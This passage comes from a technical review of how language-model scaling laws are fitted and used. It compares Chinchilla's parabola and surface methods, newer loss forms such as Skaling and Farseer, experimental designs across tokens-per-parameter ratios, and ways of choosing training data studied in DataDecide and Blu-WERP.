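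They then deliberately distorted the counts. Multiplying every count by the same factor changed the best ratio, but the ratio stayed constant across compute budgets. Adding a fixed number to every count, which affects small models most, produced values of α from 0.20 to 0.48 and made the best ratio rise or fall with compute.

Other researchers used the faulty constants before they were corrected. On Epoch AI's website, Besiroglu and colleagues listed examples, including work on the trade-off between training and serving costs, an estimate of carbon footprints, a widely read essay about running out of training text, and several of Epoch AI's own studies. These users needed the surface because it covers any combination of size and data. The envelope and the parabolas give only the best combination, which doesn't help a developer who wants to train a smaller model for longer so that it costs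 less to serve.

### Why a parabola misses the minimum

Developers of the largest models have mostly preferred the parabolas. Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*, list Google DeepMind, Meta, DeepSeek, Microsoft, Amazon and Waymo among the users. The method needs only simple regressions. It assumes more about the shape of the loss surface than it appears to, because a parabola is also a functional form, and Czech and colleagues show that this form is slightly wrong even when the data are perfect.

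To see why, suppose that the loss surface is exactly right, and measure model size by w = ln(N/N*), the logarithmic distance from the best size. Along an IsoFLOP curve the loss is then

L = E + P·(e^(−αw) + (α/β)·e^(βw))

where P is the size penalty at the best split. If α equals β, the curve is symmetric around w = 0, and a parabola fitted to evenly spaced sizes has its minimum in the right place. If α is larger, the curve rises more steeply towards small models than towards large ones. A parabola has equally steep sides, so the best-fitting one compromises by shifting its minimum towards the shallow side, and the estimated model size comes out too large. For sizes from 1/k to k times the best one, expanding the curve around its minimum gives a shift in ln N of about (α−β)·(ln k)²/10, or slightly more when the grid has few points. The error therefore grows with the difference between the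 exponents and with the square of the grid's logarithmic width.

A larger budget reduces P, which makes the valley shallower but does not change its shape in w. If every grid has the same width and is centred on the true best size, the parabola's estimate of that size is off by the same factor at every budget, so the exponent is correct and only the intercept is wrong.

Czech and colleagues confirmed this on noise-free data from invented surfaces, with 15 model sizes at each of five budgets between 10^17 and 10^21 FLOP. With equal exponents, the parabolas recovered the true law almost perfectly. With the original Chinchilla exponents of 0.34 and 0.28, they report an intercept error of 0.3% on a ±2× grid, which runs from half to twice the best size, and 4.1% on a ±16× grid. The 4.1% refers to the intercept as a logarithm, and the corresponding error in the number of tokens is 5.1%. The web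 version of the study, Open Athena's *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*, lists the errors in the recommended number of tokens at 10^24 FLOP:

| Grid around the best size | α = 0.34, β = 0.28 | α = 0.465, β = 0.155 |
|---|---|---|
| ±2× | −0.3% | −1.7% |
| ±4× | −1.3% | −6.5% |
| ±8× | −2.9% | −13.9% |
| ±16× | −5.1% | −23.1% |

Most real experiments fall between the ±4× and ±8× grids. For a text model with nearly equal exponents, this error is therefore small compared with the others described so far. The error matters more for models that combine text with images or sound, where the exponents are often further apart.

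### Grids that miss the centre

An experimenter has to guess the best size in advance to place each grid. Czech and colleagues tested bad guesses on the surface with equal exponents, where the parabola would otherwise make no error. When they centred every grid on three times the best number of tokens, fitting parabolas on a ±8× grid gave an optimum of 419 billion tokens at 10^24 FLOP instead of 408 billion, which is 2.6% too many. Narrower grids gave larger errors because they contained fewer runs near the true minimum. The exponent was still correct because the offset was the same at every budget.

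A drifting offset is more harmful. In another test, the grid was correctly placed at the smallest budget but drifted to three times the best number of tokens at the largest. Each estimated minimum was therefore off by a different factor, which tilted the line fitted through them. This made the exponent wrong, so the error in the recommendation kept growing beyond the data. On the surface with exponents of 0.465 and 0.155, drift caused errors of up to 35% at 10^24 FLOP, even on the narrowest grid.

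Czech and colleagues found visible signs of both problems in the published IsoFLOP curves of Chinchilla, Llama 3 and DeepSeek, but did not estimate how large the resulting errors were in each study.

### The Llama 3 estimate

Meta used the parabola method to plan Llama 3, whose largest model has 405 billion parameters and took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train. Czech and colleagues read the individual runs off Meta's published figure and repeated the analysis. Their parabolas gave an exponent of 0.5368 for the number of tokens, which matches the 0.537 Meta reported. They then fitted the five-constant surface to the same runs. At Llama 3's full compute budget, the optimal number of tokens was about 60% higher with the parabolas than with the surface.

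To put a cost on this gap, they estimated how much compute a perfectly split run would need to reach the same loss, and counted the rest of the budget as waste. The waste came to 6.5% of the budget, or $1.4 million, with a 90% interval of $0.4 million to $2.9 million. The dollar figure is based on Nvidia H100 chips costing $2 an hour and running at half their peak speed. The peak used appears to be about 2 × 10^15 FLOP per second, which the H100 reaches only with 8-bit or sparse arithmetic. At the chip's ordinary 16-bit peak, the same waste would cost about twice as much.

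The biases in the simulations explain little of this waste. When Czech and colleagues generated artificial runs from the fitted Llama 3 surface and added drifting centres, the parabolas wasted only 0.2% of the budget. The exponents of that surface are almost equal, so most of the 6.5% must come from irregularities in the real runs that the simulation left out. The effect of quality filtering also supports this explanation. The researchers removed points that lay too far to one side of a valley, along with whole budgets whose curves hardly bent. The parabolas and the surface then recommended nearly the same split, and the waste became negligible. The researchers had fitted the surface to the unfiltered data, so only the estimate from the parabolas had changed.

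The agreement was weaker on the reconstructed Chinchilla runs, where filtering still left 12.5% of Chinchilla's budget wasted, down from 37.9%.

### Searching two exponents instead of five constants

Many researchers avoid the surface fit because they consider it unstable. Czech and colleagues attribute the instability to large differences in how strongly the constants affect the fitting error. In one of their noise-free examples, the error was about 3.5 × 10^11 times more sensitive in the steepest direction than in the flattest, and the flattest directions consisted almost entirely of changes in A and B. An optimizer can therefore settle on α and β, then stop because the error is barely falling, while A and B are still wrong.

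Their remedy is variable projection. Once α and β are fixed, the formula is linear in E, A and B, so ordinary least squares finds the best values of those three directly for each pair of exponents. The computer only has to search over α and β. In the same example, this reduced the ratio of sensitivities to about 11. The search can also be far more thorough, because a grid of 1,024 starting points has 32 values for each of two exponents, but only 4 for each of five constants.

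They compared the methods on noisy artificial data with unequal exponents and drifting grids, fitting each method 9,216 times. The largest error in the exponent for model size was 716% with parabolas, 296% with a surface fit from a single random start, 44% with the recipe in the Chinchilla paper and 34% with variable projection. These are worst cases, and some had only two budgets with four runs at each. In a fairer test, with equal exponents and well-placed grids, the parabolas had no bias, but the variance of their exponent was about eight times that of the surface fit. The surface fit varies less because it pools the runs to estimate only five constants, while five parabolas and the line through their minima need 17.

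*Ambiguous Fits* objects that the variable projection shortcut works with squared errors in the loss itself, not with the standard Huber function of its logarithm. The paper reports, only anecdotally, that the logarithmic version extrapolates better.

Its main finding is that surfaces that fit the same runs well can give very different forecasts. The paper applied the standard recipe to four real sets of runs, including the reconstructed Chinchilla data and Llama 3, then looked for other constants that fitted at least as well as the recipe's. It extended these fits to 300 times the largest measured compute, at 20 tokens per parameter. Depending on the data set, the most optimistic and most pessimistic fits differed by a factor of 14 to 146 in the compute needed to reach a given loss.

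Part of this range comes from incomplete optimization. The paper also introduces a search that divides the possible constants into regions and discards each region that provably cannot contain the best fit. According to this search, the recipe's fitting error was between 2% and 180% above the minimum. Even perfect optimization would not remove the ambiguity. On an artificial data set, two fits with errors within 1% of the minimum differed by a factor of about 75.

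### If the surface itself is wrong

Czech and colleagues use the five-constant surface as the standard in all their comparisons, an assumption they list among the study's limitations. They generated their artificial runs from it and measured the waste on Llama 3 against a surface fitted to Meta's runs. If the true surface has another shape, the 60% gap could be partly an error in the surface fit. The 90% interval does not cover this possibility, because it comes from resampling the runs. A parabola needs only a smooth valley near the measured minimum, so it would be less affected by an error in the surface formula at budgets where runs exist. The tests on artificial data could not reveal that advantage. The agreement after filtering is better evidence because it comes from real runs, but both estimates could still miss the best split at a budget more than a thousand times larger than most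 of those measured.

The Chinchilla runs give some reason to doubt that the fitted surface is exact. On an exact surface, the best model size follows a perfect power law in compute, but Hoffmann and colleagues saw the line bend downwards at high budgets and warned that they might still be overestimating the best size of large models. The constants that Czech and colleagues obtained while checking their software are consistent with such a bend. They used only the 217 reconstructed runs below 10^21 FLOP, and their fits put the exponent a between 0.56 and 0.57, compared with 0.51 for the 240 runs that Epoch AI used. At Chinchilla's budget, their constants imply a best split of only 6 to 8 tokens per parameter, compared with 18 from Epoch AI's fit. The two analyses may also differ in how they treated outliers, so the bend is not the only possible explanation. But the optimizer mistake of 2022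 affects neither analysis, so it cannot explain this more than twofold difference. Researchers have also proposed other shapes for the surface, such as the one in *Skaling* (2026), which links the size and data terms.

A direct test would train two large models on the same compute budget, one at each recommended split between model size and training data. The result would be hard to interpret because loss changes little near the best split. With exponents like Chinchilla's, wasting 6.5% of the compute raises the reducible part of the loss by only about 1%, which ordinary variation between runs could easily hide.

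## One loss surface or a separate curve for each data ratio

A forecaster who doubts the five-constant surface can do without it by fixing the tokens-per-parameter ratio in advance. If every model trains on, say, 20 tokens per parameter, then compute determines both its size and its data, and the compute formula with its three constants describes the loss:

L = A·C^a + E

The exponent a is negative here. A forecaster who cares about several ratios can fit one such curve to each, which takes three constants per curve, or 18 for six ratios. Alternatively, the forecaster can fit a single surface L(N,D) to all the runs. The standard surface has five constants, however many ratios the runs cover.

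Separate curves treat each data ratio independently, but each curve is still a parametric fit in compute and can have the wrong shape. If the five-constant surface were exactly right, loss at a fixed ratio would be the floor plus two terms proportional to C^(−α/2) and C^(−β/2), which combine into a single power law only when α equals β. The floor would also be the same for every ratio. Separate fits estimate it for each ratio from only a fraction of the runs, even though a forecast far from the data depends mostly on the floor.

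### Fourteen curves against one surface

In August 2026, a team at Meta compared the two approaches in *Skaling*. The main data came from Farseer, a 2025 project that measured the loss for 404 combinations of model size and data, from 100 million to 6.4 billion parameters and from 1 to 512 billion tokens. The team grouped the runs into 14 ratios between 1.8 and 158 tokens per parameter, and held out the eight runs with the most compute at each ratio, 112 in all. They fitted a separate curve to the remaining runs at each ratio, and three different surfaces to the remaining runs from all 14 ratios. The table gives the average error on the held-out runs, as a percentage of the loss.

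| Law | Constants | Ratios 1.8–7 | Ratios 10–40 | Ratios 56–158 | All ratios |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate curve for each ratio | 42 | 1.32 | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.99 |
| Five-constant surface | 5 | 1.52 | 3.47 | 1.94 | 2.34 |
| Farseer surface | 9 | 0.46 | 1.20 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| Skaling surface | 6 | 0.45 | 0.88 | 0.42 | 0.60 |

The five-constant surface did worse than the separate curves in every group, so its specification bias added more error than pooling removed. The Meta team had described the separate curves as an upper bound on how well a law can extrapolate along a fixed ratio, but two of the surfaces beat them overall. The separate curves beat the Skaling surface only between 10 and 40 tokens per parameter. The difference there was 0.11 percentage points, which is small compared with the 0.39-point standard deviation of the separate curves' errors within that group.

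The Skaling law adds one exponent, k, to the standard surface:

L = (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k + E

With k equal to 1, this is the five-constant surface, in which the two penalties add up. Going from 10 billion to 100 billion tokens then lowers the loss by the same amount for a small model as for a large one. The Meta team checked this without assuming a law for the whole surface, by fitting a small polynomial around each run to estimate the local slopes. Larger models mostly gained more from extra data. A k below 1 produces this interaction between size and data, and the fits to the Farseer runs and to 134 of the team's own runs gave values between 0.31 and 0.45. The interaction lowers the loss most when both size and data are large. This probably explains why the five-constant surface did worst at the middle ratios, whose largest runs combine big models with a lot of text.

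The interaction was much weaker in other data. On Farseer's runs with computer code and on the original Chinchilla measurements, k was between 0.77 and 0.90, and the extra constant barely improved accuracy.

Separate curves cannot predict loss at a ratio nobody ran, a limitation the error figures don't reflect. With 14 curves, a forecaster can choose the best of 14 ratios for a given budget. To judge a ratio of 300, or one between two measured ratios, the forecaster has to assume how A, a and E change with the ratio, and that assumption turns the set of curves into a surface.

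A fitted surface covers any data ratio, so it can be used to choose one, but the choice depends on the surface's functional form. On the Farseer runs, the Skaling surface implies that the best ratio falls as compute grows, while the five-constant surface keeps it nearly constant. At ten times the largest measured compute, the best ratios under the two surfaces differ by a factor of about ten. The local slopes also imply a falling ratio, which supports the Skaling surface within the measured range. On the Meta team's runs, however, the fitted Skaling constants imply a rising ratio, so neither direction holds for language models in general.

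### What runs at a single ratio leave open

Fitting a surface requires runs in which size and data vary separately. Kricheli, Reid and colleagues (2026), in *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation*, showed how little a surface fit can learn from runs at one ratio. Suppose that every run has D = kN, where k is now the ratio, and that α equals β. The five-constant surface becomes

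L = E + (A + B/k^α)/N^α

The runs determine the sum A + B/k^α, but many pairs of A and B give the same sum. For example, with α = β = 0.31 and 20 tokens per parameter, the sum is 558 both for A = 400, B = 400 and for A = 480, B = 197.5. The two surfaces therefore predict the same loss for every model trained at that ratio, and further runs there cannot show which is right. At 200 tokens per parameter the sums are 477 and 518, so the part of the loss above the floor is about 8.5% higher on the second surface. For a model with a billion parameters, that is about 0.07 nats. The second surface also gives an optimal model size about four times as large at any compute budget.

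Real exponents are rarely equal, but a small difference between them helps only a little in separating A from B. With Chinchilla's published exponents of 0.34 and 0.28, the balance between the two penalties shifts by only about 15% when model size grows tenfold at a fixed ratio. Kricheli and colleagues measure the problem with a condition number, which compares how sharply the fitting error responds to the best- and worst-determined combinations of A and B. At a single ratio, this number grows as the inverse square of the gap between the exponents, so halving the gap quadruples it. For Chinchilla's exponents and the 14 model sizes in their experiments, it was between 1,000 and 10,000. Unlike specification bias, this problem occurs even when the formula is correct, and noise in the runs then makes A and B vary widely from one fit to the next.

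Runs at other ratios solve it, because each ratio determines a different sum of A and B. The ratios are informative to the extent that k^(−β) differs between them, and Kricheli and colleagues turn this into a test that a forecaster can apply before training anything:

variance of k^(−β) ≥ (1 + m)²/κ

Here m is the mean of k^(−2β) over the planned ratios, and κ is the largest condition number the forecaster will accept. For β = 0.28 and κ = 100, the ratios 20 and 400 pass because the variance of k^(−β) is 0.0151, above the threshold of 0.0123. The ratios 20 and 100 fail. However, the test is approximate. When the team calculated the exact condition number for the ratios 20 and 100 with ten model sizes, it was 80, which is below the limit of 100.

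Their recommended design divides the runs equally between two widely spaced ratios and spaces the model sizes evenly on a logarithmic scale. For example, ten runs could use a ratio of 20 and ten a ratio of 400. They checked 24 published designs, and 11 passed the test at κ = 100. The Chinchilla runs passed easily because each IsoFLOP budget contains many ratios.

The improvement they measured came from a different design, a full grid. They trained two sets of models with 5 to 77 million parameters. The first set used 12 ratios, all between 1 and 5 tokens per parameter. For the second, the grid, they trained each of ten model sizes on 12 amounts of text, up to about 55 tokens per parameter for the smallest model. They then fitted four scaling laws to each set, using five collections of text, and tested them on runs outside both sets. The grid gave the lower error in 97.3% of 1,500 comparisons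 and reduced the average error from 0.237 to 0.156. The laws fitted to the first set had matched their own runs better, with an R² of 0.985 against 0.953 for the grid.

The 1,500 comparisons cover only 50 combinations of text, law and training stage, each repeated with 30 random seeds for the fitting procedure, so they are weaker evidence than 1,500 independent comparisons would be. The grid did better in 49 of the 50 combinations. But when Kricheli and colleagues drew equally large subsets from ten public collections of runs, the grid-like subsets did better only about half the time. So for larger models, the case for the design rests mainly on the theory, which assumes that the fitted law has the right form.

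### Laws with more constants

Several groups have proposed forms richer than the Skaling law. The Farseer project's own surface has nine constants:

L = exp(a1·N^a2 + a3) + exp(b1·N^b2 + b3)·D^(−exp(c1·N^c2 + c3))

For any one model size, this law is a power law in the amount of data, with a floor. The nine constants describe how the floor, amplitude and exponent change with model size. The law therefore resembles a set of separate curves, one for each model size, joined by three smooth formulas.

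A broken neural scaling law has a single input x, such as compute, and lets the slope change along the way:

y = a + b·x^(−c0) · ∏ (1 + (x^cj/dj)^|1/fj|)^(−fj)

The product runs over n breaks, numbered by j. After subtracting the floor a, the curve has n + 1 nearly straight pieces on logarithmic axes. For each break, dj sets the position, cj the change in slope and fj how gradual the change is. The law has 3 + 3n constants, or nine with two breaks.

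*Unified Neural Scaling Laws*, from May 2026, extends this to several inputs at once, including settings such as the learning rate. Its building block is

K = b · ∏ xi^(−ci0) · ∏ (1 + (∏ xi^cij/dj)^|1/fj|)^(−fj)

where the products over i cover the inputs and the product over j covers the breaks. The full law combines sums of such blocks:

y = a0 + ((Q1 + (Q2 + 1/a1)^(−1))^(−1) + 1/a2)^(−1)

Q1 describes normal learning and the harm from badly chosen settings, Q2 describes overfitting, and a0 and a2 are the best and worst possible scores. The number of constants is not fixed. One block with two inputs and one break already has seven. The researchers choose the number of breaks by testing on the larger runs among those available for fitting.

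*Practical Scaling Laws* addresses a narrower problem, training when text is scarce and the developer has to repeat it. Its law separates D, the number of distinct examples, from T, the number the model sees in total, counting repeats:

L = E + (L0 − E)·h/(1 + h), where h = a/N^α + b/T^β + c·N^γ/D^δ

The first two terms of h correspond to the two penalties in the standard surface. The third is an overfitting penalty, which grows with model size and shrinks as the amount of distinct data increases. L0 is the loss of a model that has learned nothing. For a language model, this is the natural logarithm of the vocabulary size, so it is known in advance, leaving eight constants to fit. When data are plentiful and each example appears once, the law reduces approximately to the five-constant surface.

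### Better fits and better forecasts

Adding constants almost always improves the best possible fit to the measured runs, so a forecaster needs a backtest to tell whether they also improve forecasts. *Practical Scaling Laws* used two backtests, one holding out roughly the tenth of runs with the most compute and the other holding out the runs with the most distinct data. The table shows the approximate median percentage error in the compute test for five published sets of language-model runs.

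| Law | Constants | Chinchilla | Repeated text | Long training | Porian and colleagues | Farseer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five-constant surface | 5 | 2.3 | 9.3 | 3.7 | 9.8 | 2.2 |
| Broken law, two breaks | 9 | 6.7 | 9.5 | 12.7 | 12.2 | 10.4 |
| Farseer surface | 9 | 1.5 | 9.8 | 3.7 | 8.4 | 0.7 |
| Data-limited surface | 8 | 0.8 | 6.0 | 1.4 | 6.3 | 0.5 |

To see how much these results depended on which runs were fitted, the paper resampled those runs 200 times, refitted every law and counted how often the data-limited surface had the lower held-out error. In the compute test on these five sets, it beat the five-constant surface in 86% to 100% of the resamples and the Farseer surface in 80% to 97%. The paper also tested four sets of its own, covering images, a physics simulation and simple stories. The data-limited surface had the lowest median error in 16 of the 18 combinations of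 set and test. One exception was the compute test on the stories, where it beat the five-constant surface in only 35% of resamples and the Farseer surface in 14%.

The number of constants explains little of this pattern. The broken law has as many constants as the Farseer surface, but here it had to describe size and data through one combined input, and on all five language sets it did no better than a single-input law with three constants. *Unified Neural Scaling Laws* provides a cleaner test by comparing its full law with three simplified versions that could match the same curves if given enough breaks. The full law extrapolated best on 14 of 23 image tasks and 8 of 9 language tasks. Since the simplified versions were no less flexible in principle, the advantage must come from how the full law combines its terms.

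A richer law can also be hard to fit. In the Meta team's cross-validation on the Farseer runs, the Farseer surface had an average error of 1.73% even between measured points, compared with 0.77% for the five-constant surface. The team tried several optimizers, including the Farseer project's own, but none gave a substantially better fit.

The Skaling law adds one constant to the five-constant surface. On the same runs, this improved both fit and forecast, but it helped much less far beyond the fitted range. The error fell from 0.77% to 0.41% between measured points and from 1.48% to 0.47% for somewhat larger models. For seven runs well beyond the fitted range in both size and data, with up to 25 billion parameters, it fell only from 2.46% to 2.31%. On the Meta team's own data, the error fell from 5.17% to 0.70%, but that comparison used only three distant runs.

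The estimated loss floor is one reason for caution about long-range forecasts. On the Farseer runs, the estimate was 0.45 with the five-constant surface and 0.03 with the Skaling surface. A smaller k and a higher floor both make the curve flatten, and none of the runs is large enough to separate the two effects, so the Meta team does not conclude that loss can approach zero.

*Unified Neural Scaling Laws* reports that, even in a simulation without noise, its law could extrapolate past a break only if some of the fitted points lay close enough to the break. A forecaster can add constants for a break beyond the data, but the data will not determine their values.

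Each of these papers tested a law that its own researchers proposed, and neither *Skaling* nor *Practical Scaling Laws* includes the other's law in its main comparisons. The papers agree that the five-constant surface can be improved, but their results do not show which replacement forecasts best.

### The cost of the runs

The choice of law also affects how many models a developer has to train. The Meta team tried an L-shaped design that uses only two edges of the grid: small models with every amount of data, and models of every size with little data. On the Farseer runs, this took about a tenth of the compute of the full grid. The edges include the very high and very low ratios that Kricheli and colleagues recommend on theoretical grounds, but how much the forecasts worsened depended on the law. On the Meta team's own runs, using only the edges raised the Skaling surface's error on the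 three most distant runs from 0.70% to 1.15%, and the five-constant surface's error from 5.17% to 14.63%. Widely spread ratios help to determine a surface's constants, but they can make its forecasts worse if the surface has the wrong shape.

A forecaster who needs only the lowest loss for each compute budget can use even fewer runs. In *Amortizing Scaling Law Construction Costs*, Jha, Onuţu and colleagues (2026) compared the best-loss envelope L(C) with the surface L(N,D). The envelope requires one well-tuned result at each level of compute, while the surface requires one for each combination of model size and data, with enough variety in the combinations to separate the effects of size and data. For example, they consider the tuning runs of Porian and colleagues unsuitable for fitting a surface because those runs all have similar tokens-per-parameter ratios.

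Jha and colleagues replayed existing grids of runs as if the results were still unknown. A flexible statistical model predicted the losses of untried configurations, and a search procedure used those predictions to choose the next run, starting with runs that needed little compute and gradually allowing ones that needed more. They then fitted the scaling law to the measured losses, using the model's predictions for configurations that had not been run. They used the flexible model only inside the grid and extrapolated with the parametric law.

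On a grid of 909 English-language runs, this method recovered nearly the same envelope with 10 to 100 times less compute. It also sped up the recovery of L(N,D), but on one sparse grid with many poor training settings, it found few of the best results until it had tried almost the whole grid. With 1% of the full English grid's compute, the envelope's predictions at 10^29 FLOP differed from those of the full-grid fit by 1.6% on average. This small difference shows that the method can reproduce the full fit with less compute, but both fits use the same three-constant formula and could share a much larger error at that scale.

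## Choosing training data from one small scale or from a fitted trend

Developers also have to choose a model's training text, usually from several collections that differ in source and filtering, and they can afford to train a full-size model on only one. They need to predict which collection will make the large model perform best, but not how well it will perform. With per-setting estimates, they can choose without fitting a formula, by training one small model on each collection and picking the collection whose model scores highest. With the parametric method, they train models of several sizes on each collection, fit a trend to each collection's results, and compare the trends at full size.

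To find out which method leads to better choices, researchers must train large models on every candidate dataset, including those a developer would have rejected. Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) did this at a modest scale in *DataDecide*.

### The DataDecide models

DataDecide is a public suite of 1,050 language models covering 25 data recipes, 14 model sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, and three seeds for each combination. The recipes include web collections such as C4, Dolma and FineWeb, and variants that leave out one source, filter more strictly or mix two collections. Every model trained on 100 tokens per parameter, five times the usual rule of thumb, as is common for models meant to be cheap to serve. Each model's score is its average accuracy on ten multiple-choice benchmarks, including MMLU.

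For each pair of recipes, the winner is the one with the higher score at 1 billion parameters, averaged over the three seeds. Decision accuracy is the share of pairs whose winner a method predicts correctly. The 25 recipes form 300 pairs, and guessing would get about half of them right. Every pair counts equally, so a wrong choice between two nearly identical recipes lowers decision accuracy as much as one between a good recipe and a bad one. The target ranking is slightly uncertain because, on most benchmarks, the standard deviation between seeds at 1 billion parameters reached 2 percentage points for some recipes.

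Magnusson and colleagues tested both methods. The first ranks the recipes by their scores at one small model size. The second predicts each recipe's loss with the three-constant compute formula, converts that loss into accuracy with an S-shaped curve, and ranks the recipes by the extrapolated accuracies.

Ranking by the 150-million-parameter models got about 80% of the pairs right. Training each of those models takes about 1.4 × 10^19 FLOP, or 2% of the compute for a 1-billion-parameter model. Decision accuracy rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the compute used. Unfinished runs of a larger model predicted as well as finished runs of a smaller one that had used the same compute.

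None of the eight versions of the fitted method did better than ranking at one small scale for the same compute. A fit requires training models at every size it uses. Training all the sizes up to 150 million parameters takes about 3% of the target model's compute, 1.5 times as much as training the largest of them alone.

Five of the eight versions were closely related: the three-constant method, the same method without the loss floor, and three versions that changed only how the S-shaped curve was fitted. When Magnusson and colleagues fitted these five to every size below 1 billion parameters, their predictions missed the target scores by about 3 percentage points on average. Of the other three, two predicted accuracy in a single step and missed by 17 and 42 points, and one used the five-constant loss surface and missed by 65. Using runs at only one tokens-per-parameter ratio should do little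 harm to a forecast at that ratio, so the 65-point error probably means that the fitting failed for some recipes. The experiment is therefore good evidence against one family of fitted methods, each applied to one recipe at a time, and weaker evidence against fitted trends in general.

### When two recipes cross

Ranking recipes at one model size assumes that their order stays the same as models grow. It cannot predict a crossover, where one recipe is better for small models and another for large ones.

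An invented example shows how a comparison at one small scale can favor the recipe that is worse at larger scales. Let x = C/10^18, and suppose that two recipes have the same loss floor. The loss above the floor is x^(−0.20) for recipe A and 1.2·x^(−0.25) for recipe B. Recipe B has the higher loss at x = 1, but its loss falls faster. The two are equal when x^0.05 = 1.2, which gives x = 1.2^20, or about 38.

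| x | Recipe A | Recipe B | Recipe B if its exponent is misestimated as 0.22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 1.200 | 1.200 |
| 10 | 0.631 | 0.675 | 0.723 |
| 38 | 0.483 | 0.483 | 0.539 |
| 1,000 | 0.251 | 0.213 | 0.263 |

Recipe A does better in small runs, but recipe B does better at x = 1,000. Repeating the small runs with more seeds would only make the forecaster more confident in the wrong recipe. Ranking the recipes just above the crossover would help little, because B's lead there is so small (only 0.009 at x = 58).

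A fitted trend can predict the crossover if it gets B's exponent nearly right. If it estimates 0.22 instead of 0.25, the predicted crossover moves from 38 to about 9,100, so the fit also picks A. At x = 1,000, any estimate below about 0.226 leads to the same choice. Noise can easily produce such an error. Suppose the forecaster knows the floor and has two runs of recipe B, at x = 1 and x = 10. If the second loss is 0.048 too high, the estimated exponent is 0.22. With a floor of 1.8, that error is about 2% of the total loss, and runs with different seeds can differ by 4%.

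The same error can also produce a crossover that doesn't exist. If B's true exponent is 0.20, A stays ahead at every scale and ranking correctly picks it. But if the forecaster estimates B's exponent as 0.23, the fit predicts 0.245 for B at x = 1,000, slightly better than A's 0.251, and the forecaster picks the wrong recipe. Ranking therefore does better overall when real crossovers between the small scale and the target are rarer than the mistakes that noisy slopes cause. Ranking is also unaffected by errors that all the recipes share equally, such as small models of every recipe scoring 10 points lower than large ones.

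DataDecide doesn't establish how common real crossovers are. Magnusson and colleagues infer that there are relatively few because ranking at a single small scale succeeds, but the trends they measured crossed frequently, and they found it difficult to tell true crossovers from noise. Ranking with the 150-million-parameter models got about 60 of the 300 pairs wrong, probably because of both true crossovers and noise.

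### Benchmarks that separate the recipes

The 80% figure is for the average of the ten benchmarks, and individual benchmarks differ widely. Small models could predict the recipes' order on ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, with a hundred-thousandth of the target's compute. HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a passage, needed much more. On HellaSwag and two other benchmarks, small models were almost useless for ranking the recipes until compute passed a threshold, after which decision accuracy rose steadily. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, only unfinished runs of the 1-billion-parameter models themselves predicted the order better than chance.

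Magnusson and colleagues explain part of this by a benchmark's noise (how much scores vary between seeds of the same recipe) and its spread (how much scores vary between recipes). A benchmark can separate two recipes only if their scores differ by more than the noise in both. MMLU did well because its noise was low, and ARC Easy did well because its spread was wide.

*Signal and Noise* (2025) tested this idea on the same models. It calculated signal from the final scores of the 25 recipes at a small size, and noise from how much a model's score fluctuated over the last five checkpoints saved during training. Decision accuracy was higher on benchmarks with a higher signal-to-noise ratio when models of 60 to 750 million parameters were used to predict the ranking at 1 billion. Fitted curves also had smaller extrapolation errors on benchmarks where the target model's score was less noisy. *Signal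 and Noise* suggests that a fit's error can be smaller than this noise only by luck.

Forecasters can also change what they measure in the small models. Accuracy records only whether the correct answer ranked first. A continuous measure, such as the average probability the model assigns to the correct answer, also captures improvements that don't yet change which answer ranks first. With continuous measures, Magnusson and colleagues predicted more than 80% of the pairs correctly on MMLU, ARC, HellaSwag and two programming benchmarks, using 0.01% of the target's compute, or roughly the amount needed to train a 10-million-parameter model. On the programming benchmarks, the small models' accuracy had been almost useless for ranking datasets.

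The gain did not extend to two mathematics benchmarks, where decision accuracy stayed near chance whichever measure was used for the small models. It passed 80% only when the large models were also judged by probability, and it is unclear whether a developer should care about that target. Once the small runs used more than about a tenth of the target's compute, plain accuracy also tended to predict better than the raw probability of the correct answer.

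### How far the result reaches

The target models in DataDecide are small. A 1-billion-parameter model in the suite took about 7 × 10^20 FLOP, which is roughly 1/800 of Chinchilla's compute and only about 50 times that of a 150-million-parameter model. Over a longer range, the curves of recipes with different slopes are more likely to cross, so a developer shouldn't expect the same 80% accuracy when choosing data for a much larger model. Fitted trends would also become less reliable over that range, so it is uncertain which method the longer range would favor.

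The comparison was also somewhat uneven. The ranking results are averages over three attempts with different seeds, but each fit had only one attempt because it needed fully trained models and not every seed had been trained to the end. Any poor tuning of the smallest models may also have hurt the fits more than the rankings. All recipes at a given size used the same settings, so they would share any tuning error, and a shared error distorts slopes more than it distorts the order of the recipes.

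A developer can use a perfect ranking of recipes to choose the best one, but the ranking doesn't predict the resulting model's score. The developer still can't tell from it whether the model will be good enough to justify training.

### The Blu-WERP argument for extrapolation

Gowtham, Rupesh and colleagues (2025) instead recommend extrapolating a fitted trend for each dataset. They say that rankings of datasets often change as models grow, and cite DataDecide in support. Their paper, *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)*, describes a method for cleaning web text and compares the result with DCLM, a strong public collection.

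The team trained models of 20 million to 1 billion parameters on both collections, at 20 tokens per parameter, and used the same kind of two-step fit as Magnusson and colleagues. It predicted that accuracy at 1.5 billion parameters would be 56.4% for Blu-WERP and 54.1% for DCLM, and that the gap would widen up to 7 billion parameters.

This is weak evidence for extrapolation. The team trained no model above 1 billion parameters, so nobody can check the forecasts against a result. Two collections give only one pair to compare, which is too few to estimate decision accuracy. The paper also reports that Blu-WERP led at every size from 150 million to 1 billion parameters, so a developer who ranked the two collections at any of those sizes would have made the same choice.

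The details of the fits give further reason for caution. The 1.5-billion-parameter forecasts above come from a fit that gives extra weight to the accuracy measured at 1 billion parameters. Without that weight, the forecasts were 66.2% and 64.7%, about 10 points higher, although the order was the same. The fitted exponents, 0.066 for Blu-WERP and 0.061 for DCLM, differ by much less than the error of 0.03 that reversed the choice in the example above. The fitted loss floor for Blu-WERP was close to zero. The entropy of natural text is not zero, so the runs probably could not determine the floor, although Gowtham and colleagues count the low value as an advantage of the data. They also warn that forecasts may be less accurate more than two to three times beyond the fitted range, and 7 billion parameters is seven times beyond it in size and about 49 times in compute.

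The argument is still sound, because if two recipes cross, ranking them below the crossover can't identify the one that is better above it. But Blu-WERP doesn't provide a case where extrapolation revealed a crossover.

### Later methods tested on the same models

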